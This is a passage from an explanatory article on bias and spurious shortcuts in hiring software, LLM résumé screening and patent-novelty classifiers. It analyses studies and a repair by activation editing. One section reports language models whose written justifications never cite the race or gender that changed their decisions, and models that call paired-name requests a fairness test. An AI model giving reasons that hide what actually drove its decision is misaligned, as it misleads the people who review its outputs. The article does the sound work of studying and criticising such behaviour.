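
After corrections, Thalamus put the accuracy at over 99.3%. If each of seven grades had a 0.7% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, about 4.8% of applicants would have at least one wrong grade. Errors probably cluster in badly scanned transcripts, so fewer applicants would be affected, but each would have more wrong grades.

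Thalamus had received only ten reports of inaccuracies among more than 4,000 customer enquiries, but this is a poor measure of how many errors there were. Applicants had no portal where they could check their extracted grades, so reviewers had to notice the mistakes, and a reviewer who trusted the displayed grade would not have reported it. The company says that reviewers found the correct grade in every case it investigated, and that reviewers could not use the extracted grades to filter, sort or automatically reject applicants.

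### An applicant with three leaves of absence

The claim about a learned pattern comes from Chad Markey, a medical student who applied to 82 residency programs for the 2025–26 season and received a string of rejections. WIRED published his story in 2026. According to Futurism's summary of the WIRED article, Markey had good grades and at least ten published papers, but he had also taken three leaves of absence because of a severe autoimmune disease. His record listed the leaves as voluntary, and he suspected that Cortex was penalising him for this.

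According to Konkel (2026) in *The Algorithm Ate My Residency (And Other Stories for Employers)*, Markey used AI coding tools to build his own version of the software from the company's patents, then tested it on 6,000 artificial applicants. His version reportedly scored applications much higher when they described a leave of absence in accurate medical terms than when they attributed it to "personal reasons".

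The experiment shows how a system like the one in the patent could behave, but a patent doesn't prove that a company used what it describes. Thalamus denied that it had scored or ranked any applicants by algorithm that season. Konkel, an employment lawyer, nevertheless writes that Cortex noticed Markey's record and disqualified him, which the experiment can't establish.

Even the role of Cortex in his rejections is uncertain. Five of the 82 programs told WIRED that they didn't use it, and Futurism points out that this doesn't mean the other 77 did. Thalamus says about 1,500 programs use Cortex, but in mid-October 2025 it said that only about 10% of residency programs had used it to evaluate and select applicants.

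Futurism treats Markey's later successes as the "smoking guns". He emailed residency administrators directly, received ten offers, and got a psychiatry place at Columbia University. This suggests that programs had overlooked a strong candidate, but it doesn't show why, because a personal email can attract attention whatever the reason for the earlier rejection. Human reviewers may have been wary of his three leaves of absence, even though he had explained the medical reasons in a letter with his applications.

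The evidence therefore establishes the grade errors but not a penalty for leaves of absence. Researchers could test for a penalty directly by giving the real software pairs of applications that differ only in how they describe the leave, much as the German journalists did with their video clips. Thalamus could also release records of which programs opened Markey's application in Cortex and what they saw there.

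### Why rejected applicants seldom learn the reason

Few applicants could investigate as much as Markey did, and most would have little reason to suspect software. A typical online job advert now attracts about 250 résumés, according to Harvard research described by Communications of the ACM, and four to six applicants get a first interview. About 98% are therefore rejected before a first interview, even if the screening works perfectly. Applicants who know only their own result can't detect a bias, because that requires comparing the results of many applicants.

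Applicants may not know that software was involved. In 2018 Goodman and other critics told Dastin that this could make it very difficult to sue an employer. Quartz reports that large job platforms confirm they use AI but don't have to disclose exactly where or how. Raghavan says that vendors treat their models as intellectual property and have no obligation to publish evidence that their assessments work. Employers may therefore be unable to explain a rejection.

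The cause may also be a rule someone wrote deliberately. Joseph Fuller, who led the Harvard research, says that half of US employers would automatically exclude anyone who has been out of work for more than six months. To a person returning from a long illness, that rule would look the same as a pattern learned from past hiring. But an employer can correct the rule just by changing the settings, whereas a learned pattern can persist through other clues.

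Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to have hiring tools audited for bias and to tell applicants who live in the city about the tool and the characteristics it considers. The notice doesn't include the reasons for a particular person's low score.

Lawsuits can reveal more, because each side can demand internal documents from the other. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023 (*Mobley v. Workday*), after more than 100 unsuccessful applications to employers that used its products. He alleged discrimination by race, age and disability, which Workday denies. A federal judge in California ruled in July 2024 that the company could be liable as an agent of those employers. In May 2025 the judge gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

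The case could force Workday to disclose what its software scores, what data it was trained on, and how often it rejects older applicants, although a court can seal those documents. Even proof that older applicants fared worse would not identify the cause, because an employer's own limit on years of experience could produce the same gap as a model that had learned to rank recent graduates higher.

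## Language models that screen résumés

Employers increasingly screen applicants with large language models. Outsiders can test these models directly, which they can't do with most commercial hiring software. A large language model is a neural network that first learns to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text (pre-training). Developers then train it further to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers (post-training).

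Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave several language models identical résumés under different names. In simple tests, the names made almost no difference. When they added a strict selection rule or details about the company, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, consistently favouring Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

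### One résumé in four versions

The method comes from economists, who have long sent employers identical applications under different names and compared the replies. Karvonen and Marks used up to 120 real résumés from people in information technology. They made four versions of each, with names and pronouns that suggested a Black woman, a Black man, a White woman or a White man. They then used the model to make a yes-or-no decision about interviewing each candidate. All four versions had the same qualifications, so a consistent gap between groups must come from the names and pronouns.

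Every prompt also included one of four instructions not to discriminate. The shortest was a reminder that discrimination is illegal. Another warned of legal consequences and prohibited both favouring and penalising disadvantaged groups. A third asked the model to check its hidden assumptions, and the longest set out principles of fair hiring over several paragraphs.

For the realistic test, the team added the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. The table shows results for four models with publicly available parameters when Meta was the employer. The race gap is the interview rate for Black candidates minus the rate for White candidates, in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions.

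| Model | Race gap, simple test | Interview rate, simple test | Race gap, Meta details | Interview rate, Meta details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 87% | 11.6 | 40% |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 86% | 10.3 | 53% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 93% | 3.8 | 83% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 95% | 2.1 | 80% |

Three commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o, had average gaps between 6.6 and 8.9 points with the same details. Gender gaps were generally smaller.

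No instruction worked best for every model. With the short legal reminder, GPT-4o's race gap was 1.3 points, but Mistral's was 14.4. The warning about legal consequences reduced Mistral's gap to 4.1 points, but GPT-4o's was 7.1. An employer who tested an instruction on one model would learn little about how it works on another.

### Why company details matter

Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's culture page might be causing the gaps, because it praises teams with a broad range of perspectives. They deleted all such language and tested the commercial models again, but the gaps stayed about the same size. Descriptions of General Motors and Palantir also produced gaps in the same direction.

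The interview rates in the table suggest another partial explanation. In the simple test, the models accepted nearly everyone, so a slight preference could change few decisions. The company details made the models more selective, which put more candidates close to the cut-off.

Suppose candidates' scores follow a bell curve and a Black-sounding name raises a score by a fixed amount. If that amount produces Mistral's gap of 11.6 points at an interview rate of 40%, it would produce a gap of about 6 points at 87%. The measured gap in the simple test was 1.9 points, so greater selectivity can't explain the whole change.

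The answer format also mattered. When the commercial models had to write a short justification first, the race gap with the Meta details was close to zero for Gemini, about 2 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about 4 for GPT-4o. The team then told the models that more than 200 people had applied for 10 interview places, and to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10%. The gaps rose to between 7 and 8 points for Gemini and Claude, but only to about 5 for GPT-4o.

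According to the paper, written reasoning eliminated the bias and the selection rule brought it back. That describes Gemini better than GPT-4o, whose gap changed little. But GPT-4o accepted few candidates under the strict rule, so a small gap in percentage points could be a large relative difference. With one instruction, for example, it accepted 12.6% of Black candidates and 6.3% of White candidates.

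### A college in place of a name

Even after names are removed, other details in a résumé can reveal a candidate's race. To test this, Karvonen and Marks took anonymised résumés and added one line saying that the candidate belonged to a college's alumni technology network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or a predominantly White one in the same two cities (Georgetown or Emory).

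With the Meta details, Mistral and Gemma-3 12B each accepted candidates from the historically Black colleges 7.6 points more often on average. The gap was between 2 and 3 points for the other two open models.

A college's name also indicates its prestige and the subjects it is known for, so this test alone doesn't prove that the models were responding to race. As further evidence, Karvonen and Marks used examples unrelated to these colleges to develop a way to remove information about race from a model's activations. Removing that information eliminated most of the gap here too.

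### Reasoning that never mentions race

An employer may not catch a model's bias by reading its explanations for its decisions. Karvonen and Marks searched the justifications for keywords and had GPT-4o review them. They found no justification that mentioned race or gender, even where the interview rates differed clearly.

In this test, Claude Sonnet 4, which developers had trained to reason at length before answering, accepted Black candidates and women 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Its decision on 63 résumés changed when the name and pronouns changed, and again its reasoning never cited race or gender.

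One of these résumés described a long career in military information technology. The model recommended an interview when the candidate was named Tamika Williams, calling the candidate's core skills transferable. It recommended rejecting the same résumé under the name Todd Baker, citing an outdated résumé format and a lack of experience at modern technology companies. Each explanation sounds reasonable by itself, so a reader would notice the problem only by comparing the two.

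Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested seven models on résumés from the same project and got more mixed results. They found race and gender gaps of about 3 to 5 points, in the same direction as before, that the models' reasoning mostly didn't mention. But in many other cases the reasoning did cite the trait. They define citing broadly, counting even a statement that gender is "not a factor", and some of their edits stated the trait openly, as in "male Director". An employer who reads the reasoning may therefore catch some biases, but can't infer that a model is fair from reasoning that doesn't mention race or gender.

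### Moving activations to the midpoint

Because instructions were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks edited the models' activations. A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. As in the image networks, information about one trait can be spread over many of these numbers. A direction describes such a pattern by giving each number a weight.

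To find the direction for race, the team used artificial descriptions of decisions, such as whether to hire someone or grant them credit, with people of different races in them. They ran the model on these texts and averaged the activations at each layer for each group. Call the two averages $r_+$ and $r_-$. The direction *u* is the difference between them, after dividing each number by its usual spread σ and scaling the result to a length of 1:

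$$u = \frac{d}{\lVert d \rVert}, \qquad d = \frac{r_+ - r_-}{\sigma}$$

The position of an activation *v* along this direction is $\langle v, u\rangle$, which means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the results. The midpoint between the groups is

$$b = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\langle r_+, u\rangle + \langle r_-, u\rangle\big)$$

While the model reads a résumé, the method moves each activation to this midpoint and leaves everything at right angles to the direction unchanged:

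$$v' = v - \big(\langle v, u\rangle - b\big)\,u$$

It does this for race and gender together, at every layer and for every token. The model's parameters stay the same.

This example uses two numbers, though real activations contain thousands. Suppose the group averages are (6, 3) and (2, 0), and both numbers have the same spread. The difference between the averages is (4, 3), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.8, 0.6). The groups' positions along this direction are 6.6 and 1.6, and the midpoint is 4.1.

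Suppose the same résumé produces the activation (7, 5) under one name and (3, 2) under another. Their positions are 8.6 and 3.6. The first is 4.5 too high, so the method subtracts 4.5 × (0.8, 0.6) and gets (3.4, 2.3). The second is 0.5 too low, so the method adds 0.5 × (0.8, 0.6) and also gets (3.4, 2.3). Because the two activations are now identical, the name no longer affects what later layers compute.

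A simpler method would set the position to zero. In this example, zero lies well outside the range between the two groups, so later layers would receive activations unlike any in training. The Gemma-3 models stopped giving valid answers when the team tried this.

### What the repair achieved and what it cost

The next table shows the same four models with the Meta details, before and after the edit. The test score is for MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

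| Model | Race gap, before → after | MMLU score, before → after | Interview rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 → −0.6 | 79.9% → 79.8% | 40% → 33% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 → 0.2 | 73.2% → 69.5% | 53% → 67% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 → 0.5 | 77.3% → 76.2% | 83% → 87% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 → −0.5 | 75.7% → 75.2% | 80% → 79% |

According to the paper, the remaining bias was typically under 1 point and always below 2.5. Those figures are averages over the four instructions, so gaps in opposite directions cancel out. With one instruction, Gemma-3 12B still favoured women by 5.4 points after the edit. In the college test, the same model's gap reversed, and it favoured the predominantly White colleges by about 2 points.

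The edit also changed how many candidates some models accepted overall. Correcting bias can't fully explain the changes in interview rates, though Karvonen and Marks attribute them mainly to that. Before the edit, Gemma-3 12B accepted about 48% of White candidates and 59% of Black candidates. If the edit had only made the groups equal, the new rate should lie between those figures, but it was 67% for both. Mistral's new rate was slightly below its old rate for either group. An employer who used this method would have to recheck the overall interview rate as well as the gap between groups.

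Even so, the repair transferred well. The directions came from short artificial texts, but they also worked on real résumés, with several prompts, and with a clue that the artificial texts did not contain. Nguyen and Tan had earlier erased information about race from two smaller models, but this removed only about half the bias and transferred poorly between prompts.

### A gap that changed sign

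Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, found that the racial gap reversed between generations of models. They showed each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of profiles matched to real job adverts, with the two profiles in a pair identical except for the name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, accepted White-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often than Black-sounding ones. Human employers in a large field experiment favoured White-sounding names by 1.6 percentage points.

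None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White-sounding names. Nine favoured Black-sounding names by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and the other four had no clear gap. GPT-3.5-turbo was also the only model that significantly favoured men.

Gao and colleagues think changes in post-training caused the reversal, but their older generation consists of a single model. Other tests of models from that period give conflicting results on gender. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested seven models from 2023 and early 2024, including GPT-3.5. Overall, the models were about 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé. But when asked what salary to offer, five of the seven suggested less for women. The direction of a bias can therefore depend on the question as well as the model's age.

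The preference for women also appears with Japanese résumés. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, tested five models in Japanese, using 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format and 12 pairs of male and female names. On a scale from 1 to 10, candidates with female names scored 0.16 points higher on average. The gap was clear in four of the models and uncertain in Llama 3.3. An instruction to ignore name and gender reduced the average gap only to 0.14, a change that could be due to chance.

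When Hoffstedde and colleagues removed the names, the gap almost disappeared. Their design guaranteed this result, because the male and female versions differed only in the name. They conclude that the name is the main source of information about gender, but real résumés contain other clues, such as the colleges in Karvonen and Marks's test. Replacing the name with a placeholder also led GPT-4o to refuse to evaluate 42% of those résumés.

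### Why the studies disagree

The newest models may show no gap between demographic groups, at least in simple tests. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, with 40,726 requests. The models rated, accepted or ranked applicants for jobs, loans and emergency care. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap between Black and White candidates was 0.2 points, which was within the margin of error.

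The models accepted 56% of these job applicants, so the pass rate was not high enough to hide a preference. But the prompts were minimal, like those in Karvonen and Marks's simple test, where the gaps were also close to zero. So the new result doesn't show how these models would behave if the prompt included a company description and a strict selection rule.

Vohra and Ravikiran also found that the form of the test could matter as much as the applicant's race. Being listed first raised a candidate 0.11 places in a ranking, an effect at least comparable to that of any demographic trait. The models ranked applications equal when only the names differed. When asked afterwards what such a request was for, they called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. But they also ranked applications equal that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties don't prove that the models were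 hiding a preference.

*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) used roughly 10,000 real applications without names and compared how often each group scored at or above the median. It then divided the lowest group's rate by the highest group's. Under a common US guideline, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. GPT-4o's ratio by race was 0.77, because 59.3% of Native American applicants scored at or above the median, compared with 76.6% of Asian applicants. White applicants did so slightly more often than Black applicants, the reverse of the usual result in studies that use paired names.

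These results are compatible because real groups of applicants can differ in their experience and in the jobs they apply for, while paired résumés hold both constant. A model could favour Black-sounding names and still pass fewer Black applicants because it gives weight to credentials that fewer of them have. The team works for Eightfold, which sells hiring software, and reports that the company's own product was both fairer and more accurate than the language models.

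Some systems convert résumés and job adverts into lists of numbers and rank applicants by how closely the two match, rather than asking a model for a decision. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites a 2024 audit in which such systems favoured White-associated names in 85% of comparisons. It also describes an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with advice from a simulated biased model and followed that advice up to 90% of the time. Human reviewers may therefore not correct the bias, whichever group it favours.

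### Does post-training cause the gap?

Developers sometimes publish a model both before and after post-training, so the two versions can be compared. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compared how ten such pairs chose between two candidates. The advantages for women and Black candidates were about five times as large after post-training, and the penalty for disabled candidates was two and a half times as large. Across the 20 post-trained models in the study, women were selected 13% more often than equally qualified men, Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than others.

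In the same paper, the models barely responded to qualifications before post-training, and their choices were close to random. Post-training multiplied the weight on each qualification by 3.4 to 4.5. Relative to qualifications, the preferences by race and gender therefore grew only a little, and the disability penalty shrank. Part of the apparent amplification may have occurred because post-training taught the models to do the task.

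*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) made the same kind of comparison with ten other pairs and found much weaker evidence for race and gender. Post-training moved both preferences 1.1 to 1.5 points towards Black and female candidates. The shift for race disappeared when the team left out two unusual models, and the shift for gender halved when they left out one. The results probably differ partly because Wang and colleagues stated each candidate's race and gender outright, while Bone and colleagues used names. The two studies also used different models.

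The clearest change in the second study was that post-training reduced older candidates' chances. It did so in eight of the ten pairs, and the average reduction over all ten was 3.6 points. The team signalled age through the graduation date, which may convey more than age, since the same job history can look like a slower career if it began 20 years earlier. Tests on intermediate versions of one model, Olmo, linked the change to the stage in which developers train the model on example answers. That stage also improved the model's judgement of qualifications the most.

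After post-training, the models also agreed more. The share of candidates whom at least nine of the ten models would usually reject rose from 5.6% to 17.3%, and was about 20% for older candidates and 14.5% for younger ones. Most of this agreement probably reflects similar ratings of candidates' qualifications, but it means an older applicant rejected by one company is more likely to be rejected by the next.

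Post-training does not seem to replace what a model learned earlier. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026), researchers moved activations linked to stereotypes between versions of a model from before and after post-training, and the activations worked about as well in either version. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) reports that each stage of post-training made models more likely to assume that a worker was female but did not remove the old stereotypes about which jobs women do.

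### Which kind of fault is it?

Overfitting is an unlikely cause, because the same preference appears in many models and on several sets of résumés. Copying past hiring decisions doesn't explain the direction of the preference either. Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which employers gave equally qualified Black applicants 32% fewer positive responses than White ones, so a model that copied employers would favour White applicants. GPT-3.5-turbo's results on race are consistent with such copying, but those of later models aren't.

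A model could learn a spurious pattern if race or gender predicted the preferred answer somewhere in its training data. Wang and colleagues looked for signs of this in 110,295 safety examples used to train Olmo-3. Examples that argue for a group's equal standing were 34% less common for disability than for gender, and 40% less common than for race. A model trained on such examples might learn that answers favourable to women and Black people tend to be preferred, then apply that rule to résumés. This would explain why disabled candidates don't benefit.

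Post-training also pushed Olmo-3's later layers towards selecting female and Black candidates and slightly away from selecting disabled ones. However, researchers can't show that the examples caused the preference just by counting them. To find out, they would need to post-train the same model with and without those examples and compare the gaps. For now, a side effect of post-training is the best explanation for the direction of the gap, but how much post-training contributes is unsettled.

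### Only the directions someone computed

Karvonen and Marks could remove race and gender because they had decided in advance to look for them. The method needs two sets of texts that differ in a known trait, because it subtracts their averages to find the direction to remove. It also leaves everything at right angles to that direction unchanged. In the example with two numbers, suppose the model represents age along the direction (−0.6, 0.8). The activation's position along that direction is −0.2 both before the edit, at (7, 5), and after it, at (3.4, 2.3), so the edit would not reduce a penalty for older candidates.

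The team averaged activations over artificial texts in which only the demographic details varied. If it had used real résumés from men and women, the difference between the averages would also have reflected the jobs that men and women tend to hold, and removing that direction could have erased relevant experience.

Arcuschin and colleagues automated part of the search. A language model reads about 30 applications and suggests traits that might affect decisions, and then software adds or removes each trait and checks whether the decisions change. This revealed that the model QwQ-32B had a 4-point preference for applicants with stronger Spanish, which earlier manual tests on the same résumés had not covered. Speaking Spanish may be an advantage in some jobs, so a person still has to decide whether the preference is a fault before removing it.

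## Patent classifiers that never read the earlier inventions

An examiner can't tell from a patent application alone whether an invention is new, because that depends on what other people published earlier. Yet Knappich, Hätty and colleagues (2026), in *Is It Novel and Why?*, trained a network that judged novelty correctly 75.2% of the time without reading any earlier document. Among language models that read the earlier document and answered in a single pass, the best scored 69.1%.

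### Claims, features and prior art

A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention. Its claims define the invention. Each claim is a single sentence that lists the invention's features, such as "a mug comprising a handle, a lid and a sensor that measures the temperature of the drink". Prior art is relevant information that was already public.

A claim is novel over an earlier document if that document fails to disclose at least one of its features. For a claim *C* with features $f_1$ to $f_n$ and an earlier document *D*, this can be written as

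$$\text{novel}(C, D) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} d(f_i, D)$$

where $d(f_i, D)$ is 1 if the document discloses the feature and 0 if it doesn't. If an earlier patent describes a mug with a handle, a lid and a temperature sensor, the product is 1 and the claim is not novel. If it describes only the handle and the lid, the claim is novel over that patent, although the examiner may still reject it because adding a sensor was obvious.

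Risch and Hewel (2020) explain in *PATENTMATCH* that European search reports mark these cases with letters. An "X" document discloses the whole invention, and one is enough to refuse a claim. A "Y" document makes the invention obvious, and an "A" document is only technical background.

An examiner therefore needs the earlier inventions as well as the wording of the claim. The claim about the mug was novel only until someone described such a mug, but a classifier whose only input is the claim has to give the same answer before and after.

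### Two versions of the same invention

Knappich and colleagues built their dataset, FiNE-Patents, from European Patent Office records. When an examiner finds that a claim lacks novelty, they write an opinion that identifies the closest earlier document and lists the passages that disclose each feature. The applicant usually responds by narrowing the claim. For example, they might add "wherein the sensor sends the temperature to a telephone" to the mug claim. If the new feature is enough, the office grants the patent.

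The team collected applications from computing, speech processing, digital communication and imaging. They labelled the first version of each claim "not novel" and the granted version "novel". They kept only applications that ended in a grant, so the labels separate early from final versions of claims rather than good inventions from bad ones.

Amending a claim changes its text in recognizable ways. Granted claims tend to be longer, since applicants add limitations. They also contained 12.1 reference numerals on average, compared with 0.3 in the first versions. Reference numerals identify parts of a drawing, as in "a lid (12)", and applicants often add them during examination. Like the metal token on a chest X-ray, a numeral indicates where an example came from but is irrelevant to the question the classifier is meant to answer.

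The team removed both clues before training any models. They deleted the numerals from every claim, then sorted the claims by length into 100 groups and discarded claims from the more common class until each group had equal numbers of novel and non-novel claims. This reduced about 8,800 claims to 3,658. The 75.2% score was measured after this clean-up.

The descriptions that accompany the claims contained a third clue. Descriptions in granted patents mentioned the closest earlier document 0.75 times on average, while those in first versions almost never did. No model in the study took the descriptions as input, but adding them would give the network another way to recognise the granted version.

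### The clues that remained

The claim-only network was BERT, a language model that Google introduced in 2018 and that developers often adapt to classification tasks. Knappich and colleagues trained it on 1,454 claims and tested it on 1,844 others. To find out what BERT might be using, they trained a logistic regression on the same task, because its weights are easy to read. Its inputs were the numbers of words and features in the claim, the technical class, and the 500 most important words and short phrases.

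This simple model scored 66.3%, achieving about two thirds of BERT's gain over guessing. Its most important inputs included phrases that narrow a claim, such as "wherein" and "characterized", along with certain technical classes, the number of features and the amount of punctuation.

BERT did not necessarily use the same clues. To compare the two models' answers, the team calculated Cohen's kappa, which corrects the share of cases where they agree, $p_o$, for the share expected by chance, $p_e$:

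$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The result was 0.45. Given how often each model predicted "novel", this means they agreed on about 73% of the claims. If their errors had been unrelated, they would have agreed on about 59% based on their accuracy alone. Both models evidently used some of the same clues, but BERT also used something the simple model lacked, which nobody has identified.

The clean-up itself may have made the technical class a clue to the label. Every application originally supplied one first version and one granted claim, so its field could hardly predict the label. Suppose that claims in one field grow from 100 to 150 words during examination, and claims in another grow from 150 to 200. Balancing by length removes the 100-word claims, which are all first versions, and the 200-word claims, which are all granted. It keeps the 150-word claims, which are granted claims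 from the first field and an equal number of first versions from the second. The field now predicts the label perfectly, although length no longer does. Real fields overlap far more than this, so the effect would be weaker.

The number of features is also a less clear case than the numerals. Knappich and colleagues write that meaningful predictions are impossible without the prior art, which is slightly too strong, because claims with more features really are more likely to be novel. If an earlier document has a 90% chance of disclosing each feature, independently of the others, it has a 59% chance of disclosing all the features in a claim with five, but only a 35% chance for a claim with ten. This connection would hold in other collections too, so it isn't spurious as the numerals are. An examiner still can't refuse a claim for having too few features, because the legal test is whether a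 particular document discloses them.

### What the classifier would do at a patent office

BERT's reliance on traces of editing looks like skill on held-out claims because they share the training claims' history of amendment. A patent office would use BERT on new applications, which are first versions that no examiner has objected to yet, so the differences between original and amended claims that BERT learned to detect would be missing.

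BERT's reported scores imply that it correctly classified about 85% of the rejected claims and 65% of the granted ones. If novel first versions of claims read like other first versions, BERT would wrongly label about 85% of them not novel. FiNE-Patents can't be used to test this, because all its novel claims are granted versions.

### A test made from BERT's mistakes

To check whether other models used the same clues, the team built a second test from claims that BERT had misclassified. BERT had made about 457 mistakes, only 139 of them on rejected claims, so balancing the two classes left 278 claims. In these claims the clues mostly point to the wrong answer, so a model that relies on them should do much worse than on the full test.

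| Model | Reads the earlier document | Full test | BERT's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | No | 75.2% | 0% |
| Logistic regression | No | 66.3% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | Yes | 61.4% | 62.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, with reasoning | Yes | 65.1% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Yes | 69.1% | 65.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, several attempts combined | Yes | 70.7% | 67.5% |

BERT scores zero by construction, because the test contains only claims that it got wrong. The logistic regression's score fell from 66.3% to 36.3%, well below guessing, which confirms that it relies on some of the same clues as BERT.

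The language models' scores barely changed. With only 278 claims, the 95% margin of error around 65.1% is nearly 6 percentage points either way, so the drop from 69.1% could be due to chance. The test can rule out heavy reliance on BERT's clues, but not slight reliance. Knappich and colleagues advise using this set only to detect such reliance, not to rank models.

They cite the language models' negative agreement with BERT on this set as further evidence that the models use different clues from BERT. This adds little, because BERT is always wrong there, so any model that does better than guessing must disagree with it more than half the time. The low to moderate agreement between BERT and the language models on the full test is better evidence.

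### Why the language models did not use the clues

The language models had less opportunity to learn these clues. The team trained BERT and the logistic regression on labelled claims but gave the language models only instructions and the documents, so the language models never saw that "wherein" tended to go with the label "novel". The paper concludes that language models are robust to these spurious patterns, but the experiment shows this only for models not trained on such data. If a company fine-tuned one on thousands of labelled claims, training would reward it for using these clues, as it did with BERT.

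Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell from 61.4% to 53.7% without the earlier document, which is further evidence that the models used it. The drop also makes it unlikely that this model was only recalling which claims the office had granted. The lower score is still a little above guessing, perhaps because the model used a claim's breadth or had learned about similar inventions in training. The team did not repeat the check with the larger models.

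### Asking which feature is new

A yes-or-no answer is of little use to an examiner, even when correct. Knappich and colleagues therefore also asked the language models to cite the passages that disclose each feature and to name the features that make a claim novel. A model that never reads the earlier document can't cite passages from it, so the citation task removes the main advantage of the claim-only shortcut.

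They scored the second part by comparing the text a model marked as new with the text the applicant had added before the grant. Qwen3.5-397B had an F1 score of 44.7% when it examined the whole claim at once and 59.7% when it examined each feature separately. Simply looking for features whose wording didn't match any passage gave 30.9%. Some additions may only clarify a claim, so even an expert would probably not score 100%.

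When the same model examined features separately, its accuracy on whole claims fell from 69.1% to 63.3%, and it called only 30% of claims novel, although half were. With the same method, the smaller Qwen3-30B called 88.5% of them novel. Giving that model the examiner's list of relevant passages hardly changed its accuracy, so finding the right passages was evidently not its main difficulty.

### The same check on American records

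FiNE-Patents shares this weakness with *PANORAMA* (Lim, Nam and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 8,143 examination records from the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO). In one of the PANORAMA tasks, a model receives a claim and the relevant paragraphs of the patents that the examiner cited. It must decide whether the claim lacks novelty, is obvious, or should be allowed.

Guessing scored 32.3% on this task. GPT-4o scored 34.7% when it answered directly and 32.2% when it reasoned first. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better with reasoning, at 45.4%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored below guessing with or without reasoning. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones might do better.

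Knappich and colleagues then trained a classifier made of many small decision trees on the PANORAMA claims alone. It scored a macro F1 of 41%, higher than most of the language models that were given the prior art. They don't report which clues it used.

The labels limit how well any model can do. Lim and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract the reasons for rejection from the examiners' documents, then had patent professionals check 1,874 claims. The professionals flagged errors in 7.5% of the claims, nearly all in the legal ground for rejection, which is what models must predict in this task. They also disagreed with each other on about a third of the claims.

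In the strictest version of PatentMatch, a dataset by Risch and Hewel, every claim appears exactly twice, once with a paragraph from an X document and once with a paragraph from an A document, so any rule based on the claim alone is right exactly half the time. BERT, given both texts, scored 52%.

The two tasks differ, so the fall from 75.2% to 52% doesn't measure exactly how much the shortcut helped. PatentMatch also takes its labels from search reports, which often cite one range of paragraphs for several claims. When Knappich and colleagues compared such reports with the examiners' detailed opinions, only 19% of the passages cited in the reports also appeared in the opinions. Many of the "X" paragraphs in PatentMatch may therefore not disclose the claim they are paired with, and even a classifier that read both texts correctly would lose points on them.

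### Predicting grants from the original application

Another way to avoid comparing drafts with final versions is to use only the text that applicants first submitted. Suzgun, Melas-Kyriazi and colleagues did this in *The Harvard USPTO Patent Dataset* (2022), with more than 4.5 million US applications filed between 2004 and 2018. They trained models to predict from the abstract or the claims whether the patent office would grant a patent. Half of the test applications in each technical field had succeeded, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

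The highest score by any model for a single field was 63.96%, on claims in the largest computing category. It came from naive Bayes, a decades-old method that in this version considers only which words are present. BERT scored 62.97% on the same claims. Suzgun and colleagues were surprised that the two did about equally well, and suspect that BERT had learned little beyond individual words.

These scores are much lower than the 75.2% on FiNE-Patents. The tasks aren't directly comparable, since a grant depends on more than novelty, but one would expect such a gap if much of BERT's success on the European data came from traces of amendment.

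The Harvard labels have a different problem because they partly reflect which applicants gave up. American applicants can keep responding to rejections, even "final" ones, as long as they pay the fees, so the team counted an application as rejected only if the office had rejected it at some point and the applicant had then abandoned it. If small companies run out of money sooner, words typical of their applications would predict rejection regardless of the inventions' quality.

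BERT models trained on applications from 2011 to 2013 were less accurate in most fields when tested on other years. Accuracy declined faster in semiconductors and wireless communication than in medical diagnosis and surgery. Models trained on one field also did not work well in most others.

Suzgun and colleagues interpret the decline as a sign that standards for acceptance changed, and more quickly in fast-moving fields. They mention *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank*, a 2014 Supreme Court decision on software patents, as one whose effect future research could study with the data. Changing standards may be part of the explanation, but a model that relies on individual words would also perform worse over time if the standards stayed the same. A term for a new kind of transistor might predict success while few people are working on the technology, then become less predictive once hundreds of applications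 use the term.

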